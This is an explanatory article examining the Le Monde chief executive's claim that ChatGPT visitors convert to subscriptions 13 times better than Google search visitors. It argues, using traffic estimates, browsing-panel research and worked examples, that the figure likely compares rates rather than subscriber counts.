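# Le Monde's claim that ChatGPT brings in more subscribers than Google

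## What did the head of Le Monde say?

Le Monde is a French daily newspaper that increasingly depends on digital subscriptions. On 10 November 2026, Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of the Le Monde group, said that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, outperforms Google search 13 to 1 in bringing the paper subscribers. He also called AI an "easy scapegoat" for publishers with low readership. Many people in the news business fear that AI services will instead draw readers away, because someone who gets an answer based on a news article may never open the article. The publisher then loses both advertising and the chance to sell a subscription. Some publishers are suing AI companies, while others are signing contracts with them, as Brooker (2026) reported in *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive*. Le Monde has signed three such contracts.

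Dreyfus was speaking at Web Summit, a technology conference held in Lisbon, on a panel called "AI: your new news editor?". He appeared with Paul Bascobert, president of Reuters, and Julie Pace, executive editor of the Associated Press (AP). Reuters and the AP are news agencies that earn most of their money by selling reports to other organisations, so an AI company is one more customer for them. Pace talked about serving "both traditional media customers and emerging AI-driven platforms", in the words of an AP press release that Editor and Publisher ran as *AP’s top editor discusses the future of news distribution* (2026). Le Monde sells mostly to individual readers. An AI company can pay Le Monde too, but its chat service also comes between the paper and potential subscribers, which is why Dreyfus talked about subscriptions.

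### From a link to a subscription

Suppose a reader in Lyon asks ChatGPT what the new budget would do to pensions. OpenAI promised users "select summaries with attribution and enhanced links to the original articles" when it announced its agreement with Le Monde in *Global news partnerships: Le Monde and Prisa Media*. The reader therefore gets a few sentences, the newspaper's name and a link. If she taps the link, her visit is a referral, which means a visit that reaches a site through a link on another service. A few paragraphs into the article, she reaches the paywall, a notice that the rest is for subscribers. Most people leave at that point. If she pays, her visit has converted. The conversion rate of a source is the share of its visits that end in a paid subscription, so if 1,000 visits from ChatGPT led to five subscriptions (the numbers are invented), the rate would be 0.5 per cent.

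She could also have reached the article through Google. She might have typed a query and picked Le Monde from the results, which this report calls a visit from "Google search". Or she might have seen the article in Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that Google shows on phones without a query. Dreyfus gave a separate ratio for each route.

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Google launched them in France on 22 July 2026, sixteen months after Switzerland, together with AI Mode, a chat-style search that answers in full text with links, as De Marchi (2026) reported in *Bérengère Farcot (Le Temps)*. A reader who clicks through from an AI Overview presumably counts as a Google search visitor in Le Monde's figures. ACPM, the French body that certifies media audiences, cannot currently tie a visit to a particular Google feature. The comparison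 between ChatGPT and Google search therefore doesn't fully separate visitors who come from AI answers from those who come from a list of links.

### The published versions of the claim

The Irish Times, in *‘Easy scapegoat’ for news publishers to blame AI for low readership* (2026), reported the claim that ChatGPT "has boosted subscriber count 13 times more than Google searches". Taken literally, that means ChatGPT brought in 13 new subscribers for every one from Google search.

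The Portuguese news agency Lusa instead reported that traffic AI agents refer to Le Monde generates 13 times more conversions into subscriptions than traffic from Google search, 26 times more than Facebook's, and 260 times more than Google Discover's. Comunidade Cultura e Arte published Lusa's account as *CEO do Le monde, Louis Dreyfus, afirma que tráfego encaminhado por IA* (2026), and the business magazine Executive Digest ran the same opening sentence that afternoon in *Web Summit* (2026). Both outlets wrote in their headlines that the traffic itself is 13 times higher than Google's. Nothing in Lusa's text supports that, and it looks like a slip in shortening a long sentence.

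Lusa's wording is also ambiguous, since "13 times more conversions" could mean more subscriptions or a higher rate per visit. Dreyfus had already given the other two ratios, 26 and 260, in an interview with the French trade title INfluencia about seven weeks after AI Overviews arrived in France. Search Engine Journal, in *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far* (2026), explicitly presented them as relative conversion rates and noted that the interview gave no actual rates, referral counts or time frame. If 26 and 260 compare rates, the 13 that Dreyfus gave alongside them in Lisbon very probably does too. That would be a much smaller claim than the one in The Irish Times, because a source with a high conversion rate can still bring in few subscribers if it sends few visits.

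The two reports also differ on where the visitors came from. The Irish Times named ChatGPT, while Lusa wrote of "AI agents", apparently meaning any AI service that fetches and summarises news. Dreyfus was probably talking about ChatGPT and Lusa generalised, because the numbers are identical to the September ratios, which were for ChatGPT alone. He could have meant AI services more broadly, since Le Monde has contracts with Meta and the AI search company Perplexity as well as with OpenAI.

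He had been making the comparison for months. In April he told Brooker, who was writing for the British trade publication Press Gazette, that a Le Monde story shown on ChatGPT won paying subscribers at 20 times the rate it did on Facebook and 50 times the rate on Google Discover.

| Report | Against Facebook | Against Google Discover | Against Google search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooker, April 2026 | 20 | 50 | no figure |
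| Search Engine Journal, September 2026 | 26 | 260 | no figure |
| Lusa, 10 November 2026 | 26 | 260 | 13 |
| The Irish Times, 10 November 2026 | no figure | no figure | 13, as subscriber count |

Between April and September, ChatGPT's conversion rate rose by 30 per cent relative to Facebook's and more than fivefold relative to Google Discover's. If ChatGPT's visitors had simply become more likely to subscribe, both ratios would have risen by the same proportion. Dividing one ratio by the other shows that a Facebook visit was 2.5 times as likely to convert as a Discover visit in April and ten times as likely by September. Either Discover visits became far less likely to produce subscriptions or Le Monde changed the way it counts. Dreyfus did not give the underlying rates to Brooker or, as far as Search Engine Journal's summary shows, to INfluencia, so we can't tell which happened. This is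 a reason to treat the 13, which has appeared only once, as a rough figure.

### Scapegoats and summaries

The words "easy scapegoat" come from the headline in The Irish Times, where they stand in quotation marks. The rest of the headline, about publishers who blame AI for low readership, is the newspaper's paraphrase. Lusa's report of the panel does not include the phrase, and Dreyfus may have used it in conversation off the stage. The agency did record two remarks that go with it. He said that several forces are converging on the news business, AI undoubtedly among them, and he rejected the idea that AI "will mean the end of journalism". (Lusa published in Portuguese, so his words here are a translation, probably of a translation.)

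Together, the remarks suggest that he sees AI as one pressure among several, and thinks a publisher who is losing readers should consider the others before blaming AI. That is a much weaker claim than saying publishers lose no readers to AI. Two months earlier, according to Search Engine Journal, he told INfluencia that news had held up fairly well in countries where AI Overviews were already running, but that health, food and motoring content may have lost up to half its audience. He was relaying conversations with other publishers and had no data to support the estimate. When he spoke in Lisbon, French publishers had less than four months' experience with AI Overviews. He also has a financial interest in the subject, since three AI companies pay Le Monde.

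According to Lusa, he also said that the news business has two problems. One is producing the news, which takes ever more resources. The other is distributing it to a wider public, and he said "it is the agents that are doing that". Search engines and social networks had already taken over much of the distribution of articles. On this view, AI services are the next distributors, and publishers should consider what terms to ask of them.

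He said publishers should form partnerships that ensure AI services cite them, pay them and send them some traffic. He considers AI an opportunity and does not think the industry can do without it. In April he had told Brooker that he also wanted other publishers to sign because he needs competitors. "If at some point I'm the only one to be able to hire journalists", he said, "I will have a market issue."

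The argument works only if readers who have seen the summary still want the article. Dreyfus told the panel that Le Monde's readers are not content with a summary and come looking for in-depth reporting. He said a citation in a chat answer therefore works as a shop window for subscriptions and gives the paper "a fantastic opportunity" to gain extra subscribers. He had told Brooker much the same in the spring, saying that the extract an AI service shows is "quite small" and that "you want the full story". This is plausible for the people who click, but those who are satisfied with the summary never reach Le Monde's site and are not counted in a conversion rate.

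### Le Monde as a business

Dreyfus measures AI services by subscriptions because his newspaper depends on them. He told Brooker that Le Monde has about 680,000 subscribers, 580,000 of them digital. Digital-only subscribers brought in €72 million in 2025, close to half of the newspaper's annual revenue, which was a little more than €150 million in 2024. Digital income of all kinds passed half of Le Monde's revenue in 2025 and is now 52 per cent. The wider group, which also publishes the magazines Télérama, Courrier International and La Vie, had revenue of €310 million in 2024 and gets about a third of its revenue from digital sources.

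Le Monde aims to pay for its journalism from digital subscriptions alone by 2027. The newsroom has 570 staff and cost an estimated €81 million in 2025, so the €72 million covered 89 per cent of it. Average revenue per digital subscriber has risen over two years from just above €10 a month to €12, or €144 a year. At that rate, covering the remaining €9 million would take about 62,000 more subscribers, if costs stay the same. The figures are not quite consistent, since 580,000 subscribers at €12 a month would already bring in €84 million. Perhaps some of the 580,000 also take the printed paper and are not counted in the digital-only total, or the average only reached €12 partway through the year.

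Le Monde fell far short of an earlier goal of one million subscribers by the end of 2025. Dreyfus has come to think of people who pay for news as a "niche audience". He believes that 70% of new subscribers in the French market already go to Le Monde, which, if true, leaves limited room to grow at home by taking readers from rivals. He is looking for growth elsewhere. The paper has published an English edition since 2022, and last year it began bundling subscriptions with Spotify and HBO Max. Even a small new source of visitors who readily pay would be valuable to a publisher in that position.

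Le Monde gained 24,000 new subscribers in July 2026 and another 24,000 in August, which Dreyfus described as record months for the company, according to Search Engine Journal. These must be gross figures, before cancellations, because the paper's total paid circulation grew by only 3 per cent in the year to January 2026. That is roughly 20,000 copies and subscriptions if one takes the 680,000 as a base, fewer than the number of new subscribers in July alone. Many of the newcomers replace subscribers who leave. The 48,000 also cover the whole business, including readers who came through Le Monde's own apps, which supplied 36 per cent of the group's traffic in August. Dreyfus did not tell INfluencia how many of the 48,000 had come from ChatGPT.

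## Does "13 times" mean 13 times as many subscribers?

Almost certainly not. The number of new subscribers that a source brings in depends on how many visits it sends as well as on how readily those visitors pay:

new subscribers = visits × conversion rate

Dreyfus's 13 very probably compares conversion rates. In that case,

subscribers from ChatGPT ÷ subscribers from Google search = 13 × (visits from ChatGPT ÷ visits from Google search)

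ChatGPT brings in more subscribers than Google search only if it sends more than one-thirteenth (7.7 per cent) as many visits. For ChatGPT to bring in 13 times as many subscribers, as The Irish Times reported, it would have to send as many visits as Google search.

In an example with invented numbers, Google search sends a newspaper 10 million visits in one month, and 0.02 per cent of them lead to subscriptions, so the paper gains 2,000 subscribers. ChatGPT sends 100,000 visits, and 0.26 per cent of them lead to subscriptions, so the paper gains 260. A visitor from ChatGPT is 13 times as likely to subscribe, but Google search brings in nearly eight times as many subscribers. ChatGPT would have to send about 769,000 visits to match Google's 2,000 subscribers, and 10 million to bring in 13 times as many.

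The ratio is still useful to a publisher because it means that one visit from ChatGPT brings in as many subscribers, on average, as 13 from Google search. In the example, it would take 1.3 million Google visits to bring in the 260 subscribers who came from ChatGPT. If people started asking ChatGPT instead of Google and the paper's search traffic fell by 13 per cent, the paper would lose as many new subscribers as ChatGPT had brought in, assuming the lost visitors would have subscribed at the average rate. A publisher could therefore truthfully report that ChatGPT visitors subscribe at 13 times the rate of Google visitors while losing subscribers to AI overall.

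### How many visits does ChatGPT send?

Le Monde has not published the number. Dreyfus told INfluencia that search engines supply about half of the visits to major news websites, according to Search Engine Journal. At a site like that, ChatGPT would have to supply almost 4 per cent of all visits to bring in as many subscribers as search. At the June 2026 congress of WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, Dreyfus reportedly described the traffic from ChatGPT as "marginal". He probably wouldn't use that word for a source anywhere near 4 per cent.

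Estimates for other websites are far lower. *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits from AI* (locaihost_data, 2026), a data blog post, uses September traffic estimates from Similarweb, a company that models how people reach websites. Across the 1,000 sites, AI chatbots sent 0.52 per cent of visits and unpaid search results sent 14.6 per cent, or 28 times as many. If chatbot visitors subscribed at 13 times the rate of search visitors, chatbots would bring such a site a little under half as many subscribers as search. Even that average overstates what chatbots send to a typical site, because 37 per cent of all the chatbot visits went to google.com. Only four of the 1,000 sites got more visits from chatbots than from search.

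News sites got 0.28 per cent of their visits from chatbots. If search supplies half of a news site's visits, as Dreyfus said, it sends 179 visits for each one from a chatbot, and chatbots would bring in about 7 per cent as many subscribers as search. Half may be too high, since search supplied only a fifth of visits at the median site in the sample. With that share, the figure would rise to 18 per cent. Similarweb's numbers are rough because the company estimates visits rather than counting them. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly 14 in the first case, and more than 5 in the second, for chatbots to bring in as many subscribers as search.

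Le Monde does better than most of the French press at drawing an audience from ChatGPT. In May 2026 *La Revue des médias*, published by France's national audiovisual institute (INA), compared the audiences that French news outlets get from ChatGPT. White (2026), in *ChatGPT-Generated Audience*, a newsletter on the media business, gave the result as "Le Monde Crushes the Competition in France". The result fits with Le Monde's contract, since Dreyfus told INfluencia that he had insisted that ChatGPT systematically cite the paper, with links.

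Le Monde could get more ChatGPT visits than its French rivals and still gain more subscribers from Google search, however. The weekly magazine Le Point received about 21,200 visits from AI services in January, roughly 16,500 of them from ChatGPT, according to Similarweb's *lepoint.fr AI Traffic for January 2026* (2026). If ChatGPT visitors subscribed at 13 times the rate of Google visitors, ChatGPT would bring Le Point more subscribers than Google search only if Google sent fewer than about 214,000 visits a month. That isn't plausible for a magazine with some 15 million referrals a month, the total implied by Similarweb's estimate that AI supplied 0.14 per cent of them. If Le Monde got 20 times as many ChatGPT visits as Le Point, or 330,000 a month, Google search would have to send more than 4.3 million visits to bring in more subscribers, and a national daily with 580,000 digital subscribers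 very likely gets more than that.

ChatGPT's share of the visits that AI services send to websites can also mislead. *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that out of every 100 people who reached a website from an AI assistant in August, 95 came from ChatGPT and fewer than three from Google's Gemini. This share compares ChatGPT with other AI assistants such as Gemini, and 95 per cent of their combined traffic could still be a very small number of visits.

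ChatGPT's share of AI referrals may also be quite different for news sites. *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on* (locaihost_data, 2026), which uses a second set of Similarweb estimates, puts it at 83.5 per cent for the typical university site but only 39.6 per cent for news sites, where Perplexity was unusually strong. If that is right, ChatGPT alone supplies about 0.11 per cent of the visits to a news site, and the estimates above overstate ChatGPT's contribution. But Le Point's 78 per cent suggests that French outlets may depend on ChatGPT more than news sites elsewhere do, so at Le Monde it may not matter much whether Dreyfus meant ChatGPT or AI services in general.

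### Why searches are not clicks

*ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a claim OpenAI made a week before Dreyfus spoke in Lisbon. Adam Fry, who is responsible for ChatGPT as a consumer product, said that its volume of "search-like queries" was now about one-fifth of Google's. This seems to suggest that ChatGPT does bring in more subscribers. If a search in ChatGPT led to a visit as often as a search on Google, and conversion rates differed 13-fold, ChatGPT would bring in 2.6 times as many subscribers as Google search.

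Fry's figure also has problems. OpenAI counts every request for which ChatGPT consults the web, but not those it answers without looking anything up, such as a request to define a word. Nouira (2026), in *ChatGPT affirme déjà peser 20 % du volume de recherche de Google*, called this definition broad and pointed out that Fry gave neither the number of ChatGPT searches nor the source of his figure for Google, so we don't know either number behind the ratio. Days later, Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, wrote that a regular report on AI use had stopped comparing AI searches with those on search engines because its compilers no longer thought they could do so reliably. The report found that AI referrals had grown but were still a small share of website traffic.

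Even if OpenAI's figure is right, a publisher earns nothing from a search unless it leads to a visit. Someone who asks Google about pensions usually has to open a link to read about the subject, unless an AI Overview has already answered the question. ChatGPT uses the articles to write an answer and includes links for anyone who wants to check something or read further. It can use a Le Monde article in thousands of answers without sending the paper any visitors.

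Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, measured the difference using browsing records from a panel of American households with desktop computers. The records cover October 2024 to July 2025, with at least 168,000 active households in every month. Because the records list individual page loads, the researchers grouped those from the same ChatGPT conversation into one session, starting a new session after a gap of more than an hour. They then counted the ChatGPT sessions and Google queries that led the user to at least one outside website.

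A referral accompanied 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1 per cent of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4 per cent of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded referral from it, compared with 9.6 per cent for Google. The gap remained when Shi and colleagues compared the two services within the same household, which suggests that it does not arise simply because ChatGPT attracts people who click less. It also remained when they adjusted for the kinds of websites people were browsing around the time.

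These results can be used to correct OpenAI's figure of one-fifth. If ChatGPT handles one-fifth as many searches as Google, and each is 5.4/31.1 times as likely to produce a visit, then it sends about one visit for every 29 from Google. That is close to the ratio of 1 to 28 in the Similarweb estimates, though the closeness is partly luck. A ChatGPT session can contain several of the requests that OpenAI counts, which would lower the true ratio of ChatGPT visits to Google visits. The sessions also include conversations in which ChatGPT never consulted the web, which would raise it. The American data end in July 2025, when ChatGPT Search was still fairly new. Still, two different methods put ChatGPT at less than half of the visits it would need to bring in as many subscribers as Google.

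| Basis of the estimate | Search visits per AI visit | Subscribers from AI as a share of those from search, at a 13-fold rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's one-fifth, if every search were equally likely to lead to a visit | 5 | 260% |
| Break-even point | 13 | 100% |
| Top 1,000 websites (locaihost_data) | 28 | 46% |
| OpenAI's one-fifth, corrected with click data from Shi and colleagues | 29 | 45% |
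| News sites, if search supplies a fifth of visits | 73 | 18% |
| News sites, if search supplies half of visits | 179 | 7% |

The last two rows are the closest to Le Monde's situation. Shi and colleagues found that websites that rely on advertising received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, which is a reason to expect news sites to do worse than average. Reference works, academic sites and software tools received larger shares, so people seem to leave ChatGPT mainly for things it can't give them in the chat.

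Some of the subscribers who arrive from ChatGPT might otherwise have come through Google. Dreyfus spoke in Lisbon of an additional flow of subscribers, but a conversion rate can't show how many are additional. Shi and colleagues found that when American households took up ChatGPT, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly and then fell, by about 39 per cent of the earlier average after five to seven months. Households choose when to start using ChatGPT, so something else in their lives may explain part of the fall. The researchers therefore also looked at a change whose timing users didn't choose, in February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. They found no detectable change in searching overall, though households that had searched little before cut back by 36 per cent. So ChatGPT probably replaces some visits from search, but the evidence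 on how many is mixed.

### Growth and the halving of November 2025

The search consultancy Previsible studied 6.7 million visits that AI services had sent to websites and found that the monthly number grew 9.9-fold between November 2024 and May 2026, according to What's New in Publishing's *AI Overviews Cost Publishers 40% of Clicks, La Gazette Readers Revolt*. At that rate, visits double about every five and a half months, and the claim could become true by 2028 for a news site that now gets 179 visits from search for each one from AI. The site would reach the break-even point in about 21 months if its search traffic held steady, and sooner if search traffic fell.

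But the growth has not been smooth. In November 2025, ChatGPT referrals in Previsible's data fell 52 per cent, from 448,000 to 213,000, before recovering the next month. What's New in Publishing linked the drop to a "model-related change" and did not say the figures covered only news publishers. Publishers risk losing traffic because OpenAI can change how ChatGPT cites and links to its sources at any time. Google has long had the same power over publishers, but a paper that gained many subscribers from both would at least not depend on one company.

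A sudden fall like this could also make the conversion rate look better. The invented newspaper gets 100,000 visits and 260 subscribers a month from ChatGPT. If its visits fell to 47,500 and the missing visitors were like the others, the paper would gain about 124 subscribers and ChatGPT's rate would stay at 13 times Google's. But if the people who stopped coming were mostly unlikely to subscribe anyway, the paper might still gain 200 subscribers. ChatGPT's conversion rate would then rise to 0.42 per cent, or 21 times Google's, in a month when it brought in 60 fewer subscribers.

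### Dreyfus's multiples from April to November

Dreyfus gave sets of multiples in April, June and September. The last column shows the conversion rate of Facebook visits divided by that of Discover visits.

| Date | ChatGPT over Facebook | ChatGPT over Discover | ChatGPT over Google search | Implied: Facebook over Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 20 | 50 | no figure | 2.5 |
| June | 70 | 173 | no figure | 2.5 |
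| September | 26 | 260 | no figure | 10 |
| November | 26 | 260 | 13 | 10 |

Between April and June, both multiples grew by a factor of about 3.5, while Facebook and Discover kept the same position relative to each other. This is what we'd see if only ChatGPT's rate had changed. Its visitors may have become 3.5 times as likely to subscribe within about two months, which would be a large change, or Le Monde may have started to count them differently. The increase could also be due to chance if the numbers are tiny. A source could go from 4 subscribers in one period to 14 in the next by luck, but a rise from 40 to 140 by luck is very unlikely.

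Facebook's position relative to Discover therefore jumped after June, when ChatGPT's lead over Facebook fell by 63 per cent and its lead over Discover rose by half. The summer was unusual because AI Overviews arrived in France and new subscriptions hit records in two months. A cheap summer offer advertised on Facebook would raise Facebook's conversion rate and might explain much of the shift, as might a new way of crediting subscriptions to sources. Dreyfus has not explained the shift publicly.

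The November figures add Google search. If ChatGPT converts 13 times as well as Google search and 26 times as well as Facebook, then Google search converts twice as well as Facebook. By the same reasoning, it converts 20 times as well as Discover. That order makes sense, because people who search for something want to read about it, while Discover shows people articles they didn't search for.

The ratios changed a lot between April and September, then stayed exactly the same until November. The most likely explanation is that Dreyfus was repeating the September figures in Lisbon, and that the 13 comes from the same calculation. If so, the 13 covers the summer of 2026 or an earlier period, including at most a few weeks when AI Overviews were available in France.

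The numbers also look rounded. All three are multiples of 13, as they would be if ChatGPT's rate were divided by three rates in the simple proportions 1, 10 and 20. Conversion rates this low often have only one or two meaningful digits in a publisher's statistics. If the rate for Google search were rounded to 0.02 per cent, for instance, the true value could be between 0.015 and 0.025 per cent, and the multiple between about 10 and 17. The break-even point would then be roughly 6 to 10 per cent of Google's visits, still far above the estimates for news sites.

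### A rate or a count?

Le Monde hasn't published its attribution rule, which determines which source of visits gets credit for a new subscription, or the underlying rates, visit counts and periods. Suppose the reader in Lyon follows a link from ChatGPT on Monday, gives up at the paywall, then finds Le Monde's subscription page through Google on Thursday and pays. Google search gets the subscriber if Le Monde credits the last visit before payment, while ChatGPT does if it credits the first. A newspaper can therefore change its multiples a good deal by switching rules, even if its readership stays the same.

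The comparison also depends on which visits Le Monde counts. Existing subscribers who search for an article on Google can't subscribe again, so including their visits makes Google's conversion rate look lower. Other visits arrive with no record of where they came from. Shi and colleagues had to leave such visits out of their referral counts, and a publisher faces the same problem. If many people who click in the ChatGPT app arrive this way, ChatGPT sends more visitors than the statistics show. Its conversion rate would stay about the same if those visitors are about as likely to subscribe as the ones Le Monde can identify.

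Some evidence suggests that the multiples compare numbers of subscribers. In April, Brooker wrote that Le Monde's stories on ChatGPT converted 20 times more often than "the same stories on Facebook". This could mean subscriptions per story, so that an article that won one subscriber through Facebook won 20 through ChatGPT. That would be much like the comparison in The Irish Times, but it is hard to reconcile with the September figures, which Search Engine Journal presented as conversion rates.

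Reading them as counts also leads to strange results. For every subscriber from Discover, there would be 10 from Facebook, 20 from Google search and 260 from ChatGPT. ChatGPT would be supplying 89 per cent of the subscribers from those four sources, with traffic that Dreyfus had called marginal a few months earlier. That would be by far the best news for Le Monde's business in years, and he is unlikely to have left a trade audience to infer it from a ratio.

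ChatGPT could bring in 13 times as many subscribers as Google only if the conversion rates were equally strange. Search brings 179 visits for each one from AI, so ChatGPT's visitors would have to be about 2,300 times as likely to subscribe. If 0.02 per cent of Google's visitors subscribed, 46 per cent of ChatGPT's would have to. Even at the much more favourable ratio of 28 to 1, about 7 per cent of ChatGPT's visitors would have to subscribe, or one in 14.

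The evidence therefore strongly suggests that "13 times" refers to the conversion rate, and that Google search still brings in more subscribers than ChatGPT. How many more depends on visit counts that Le Monde has not published. If its mix of visits resembles that of other big news sites, ChatGPT brings in roughly 7 to 18 per cent as many subscribers as Google search. Le Monde's prominence in ChatGPT may well put it above that range, but for ChatGPT to match Google search, AI services would have to supply Le Monde with at least five times the share of visits that they supply to news sites in general.

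## Why might visitors from ChatGPT subscribe more often?

Visitors from ChatGPT might subscribe more often because ChatGPT makes them more willing to pay for Le Monde, or because they were already willing to pay. If they would otherwise have subscribed through Google later, Le Monde gains no extra subscribers from ChatGPT. Only one of at least five plausible explanations requires ChatGPT to persuade anyone, and all of them could be partly true.

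### Casual readers stay in the chat

Many people who look up a pension reform only want to know when they can retire. Those who use Google add to a newspaper's search visits and leave once they have the answer, while those who use ChatGPT can get it in the chat. Someone who has read the answer there and still taps the link probably wants the whole article. The journalist Ulrike Langer, who writes a newsletter on AI in the media, argued in August 2026 that the visits that never led to subscriptions "now stay inside the chatbot".

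Filtering of this kind can raise the conversion rate even as a newspaper loses subscribers. Suppose that 100,000 people a month reach the newspaper through Google search: 95,000 casual readers who never subscribe, and 5,000 keen readers, one in 250 of whom subscribes. If they all switch to ChatGPT, nearly all the casual readers and about a third of the keen ones are satisfied with its answer and don't click through to the newspaper.

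| Invented example | Everyone uses Google search | Everyone uses ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from casual readers | 95,000 | 1,750 |
| Visits from keen readers | 5,000 | 3,250 |
| All visits | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| New subscribers | 20 | 13 |
| Conversion rate | 0.02% | 0.26% |

The conversion rate is now 13 times as high, and the paper has lost 35 per cent of its new subscribers. Nobody in the example has come to like the newspaper more. A keen reader who reaches the site is exactly as likely to pay as before, but there are fewer casual readers around to pull down the average. In general, when filtering is the only thing going on,

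rise in the conversion rate = share of subscriptions kept ÷ share of visits kept

which is 0.65 ÷ 0.05 = 13 in the example. Filtering can't keep more than all of the subscriptions, so it can produce a 13-fold rate only by removing at least twelve visits out of thirteen.

ChatGPT's filter may not be strict enough to explain a 13-fold difference in conversion rates. The referral rates that Shi and colleagues measured suggest that ChatGPT produces about 17 per cent of the visits Google would have. Even if every potential subscriber still clicked, the conversion rate would rise only 5.8-fold, so something else would have to more than double it. This calculation is rough, because the filter could be stricter for ad-supported sites such as newspapers than for the web as a whole. But many ChatGPT sessions, such as requests for help with a cover letter, have nothing to do with searching, and counting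 them makes the filter look stricter than it is.

Le Monde could test the filtering explanation with data it already has. If filtering is the main reason for ChatGPT's lead, then after AI Overviews and AI Mode reached France in July, visits from Google search should have fallen, a larger share of them should have led to subscriptions, and ChatGPT's lead should have shrunk. Nina Gould, chief innovation officer of Forbes, complained in Digiday's *How Forbes is using ChatGPT referral data to create audience cohorts* that visits from AI Mode look the same as ordinary search visits, but the test needs only the combined figure. The evidence would be more convincing if the change were largest for the kinds of article that AI Overviews summarise most often, because a special offer in August, for example, would have raised the subscription rate for all kinds.

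Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* seems to contradict the filtering explanation, but the pageview figure it relies on appears to be weak evidence of how long visitors stayed. Chartbeat, which measures audiences for publishers, found that AI services brought news sites 4.8 pageviews per article, compared with 10.6 for home and garden sites. It concluded that readers of news "aren’t staying to explore", which would mean that the people who click are casual readers. The figure appears to count how often AI visitors opened each article. News sites publish many articles that are out of date within days, so their average would be low even if every visitor read to the end.

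Le Monde can't tell from a comparison of rates whether ChatGPT created any subscribers, because the rates don't show what the 13 new subscribers in the example would have done without ChatGPT. To find out by experiment, OpenAI could stop linking to Le Monde in some randomly chosen French regions for a month, and Le Monde could compare new subscriptions from all sources there with those in the rest of the country. If subscriptions fell in the chosen regions, the drop would show how many the links had been adding.

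### The extract as a sample

Dreyfus says a citation in ChatGPT advertises the article to readers, who then want the full story. He told Brooker that he keeps the paper off all-you-can-read news apps such as Cafeyn because they "give the impression to the public that our content was available for free", whereas an AI service provides only a small extract.

An extract in a ChatGPT answer could raise the conversion rate by making people want to read more or by filtering out those less likely to subscribe. These have opposite effects on the number of subscribers, so OpenAI could tell them apart by showing a longer extract to a random half of the people who ask about a subject Le Monde has covered, then comparing subscriptions per thousand people who saw the answer. If the extract mainly filters, the longer version would lead to fewer clicks and fewer subscriptions, though a larger share of those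 who clicked would subscribe. If it mainly makes people want to read more, the longer version would lead to more subscriptions. Subscriptions per click might rise in either case, so that measure wouldn't separate the two effects.

No such test is public, and there is some reason to doubt that the sample effect is large. ChatGPT often combines several sources and paraphrases them, so the reader has sampled ChatGPT's writing more than Le Monde's. She also learns that Le Monde has an article on exactly what she asked about. That may be very valuable to a newspaper, but she would learn the same from Google's results.

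### Who uses ChatGPT

People who use ChatGPT may be better customers for a newspaper than people who don't, perhaps because they are richer, better educated or more used to paying for digital subscriptions. Online shopping offers some evidence for this. Kaiser and Schulze (2026), in *Frontiers: ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, studied 973 online shops and found that those with the most technology enthusiasts among their visitors got 3.8 times as large a share of their traffic from ChatGPT as those with the fewest. Shops with younger visitors got 5.5 times as large a share as shops with older ones. At shops with younger visitors, and at those with more technology enthusiasts, ChatGPT visitors bought more often than visitors from Google search, though across all the shops they bought less often.

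The age of ChatGPT's users might make them less likely to subscribe, however. Young people are leading the adoption of chatbots in France, according to Médiamétrie's *Young people at the forefront of the conversational AI revolution*, and students are not an obvious market for a €12 subscription. The people who ask chatbots about the news may be a little older. The Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) reported more growth in this habit among people aged 25 to 44. It also reported that only 4 per cent of people in the UK used chatbots for news, against 14 per cent in South Korea. A group that small could easily differ from other readers in ways that affect subscriptions.

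The Financial Times faced the same difficulty with a different use of AI. Digiday reported that conversion rates rose by 290 per cent after the paper put an AI system in charge of its paywall. But the system covers only the 30 to 40 per cent of readers who consent to tracking. Digiday warned, in a passage Roush quoted on a business journalism site, that these readers may have been "more likely to subscribe anyway".

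To find out how much the users themselves matter, Le Monde could study readers who have free accounts. It knows something about their age and reading habits, so it could compare those who arrived from ChatGPT with similar readers who arrived from Google. If the 13-fold gap shrank to threefold in this comparison, most of it would be due to who uses ChatGPT. A survey of new subscribers could add their income and other subscriptions.

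### Accidental visits and habitual ones

A multiple can be large because few visitors from the source used for comparison subscribe. In the figures that Comunidade Cultura e Arte published, ChatGPT's multiple over Google Discover is 20 times its multiple over Google search. The ChatGPT visitors are the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes entirely from the gap between the two Google services, which is larger than the gap between ChatGPT and Google search.

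Discover probably does badly because its visitors weren't looking for anything. Someone waiting for a bus might tap a headline on their phone and stop reading when the bus comes. Facebook also brings many visits like this, and such visitors seldom subscribe. Visitors from almost any source that people use on purpose would subscribe to Le Monde at many times the rate of Discover's visitors.

Google's conversion rate may also be lower because many people use it to reach a newspaper's front page, typing the paper's name instead of its address. Some of them already subscribe. Others have read the free articles for years and know the paywall well, so one more visit is unlikely to change their minds. Few people would open ChatGPT just to get to Le Monde's front page. Le Monde could measure this effect by excluding front-page visits and existing subscribers, then comparing the conversion rates of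 people who reached the same articles from each source. Dreyfus's April figures for Facebook and Discover may already provide part of this comparison, since Brooker wrote that they concerned the same stories.

### Which link gets the credit

Suppose a woman has listened to Le Monde's podcasts for a year and decides to subscribe. She asks ChatGPT what a subscription costs, follows the link and pays. Last-click attribution credits a subscription to the last link clicked before payment, so it would credit hers to ChatGPT and none of it to the podcasts.

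A small share of visitors like her could produce a large multiple. In the earlier example, a newspaper gained 260 subscribers from 100,000 ChatGPT visits, while the same number of Google visits would have brought 20. So 240 people who had already decided to subscribe, or about one visitor in 417, could account for the gap. Such people also use Google, but they are among far more visitors who came for an article. Le Monde could check this explanation by separating ChatGPT visits that began on an article from those that began on the subscription page, and by looking for earlier visits from the same person.

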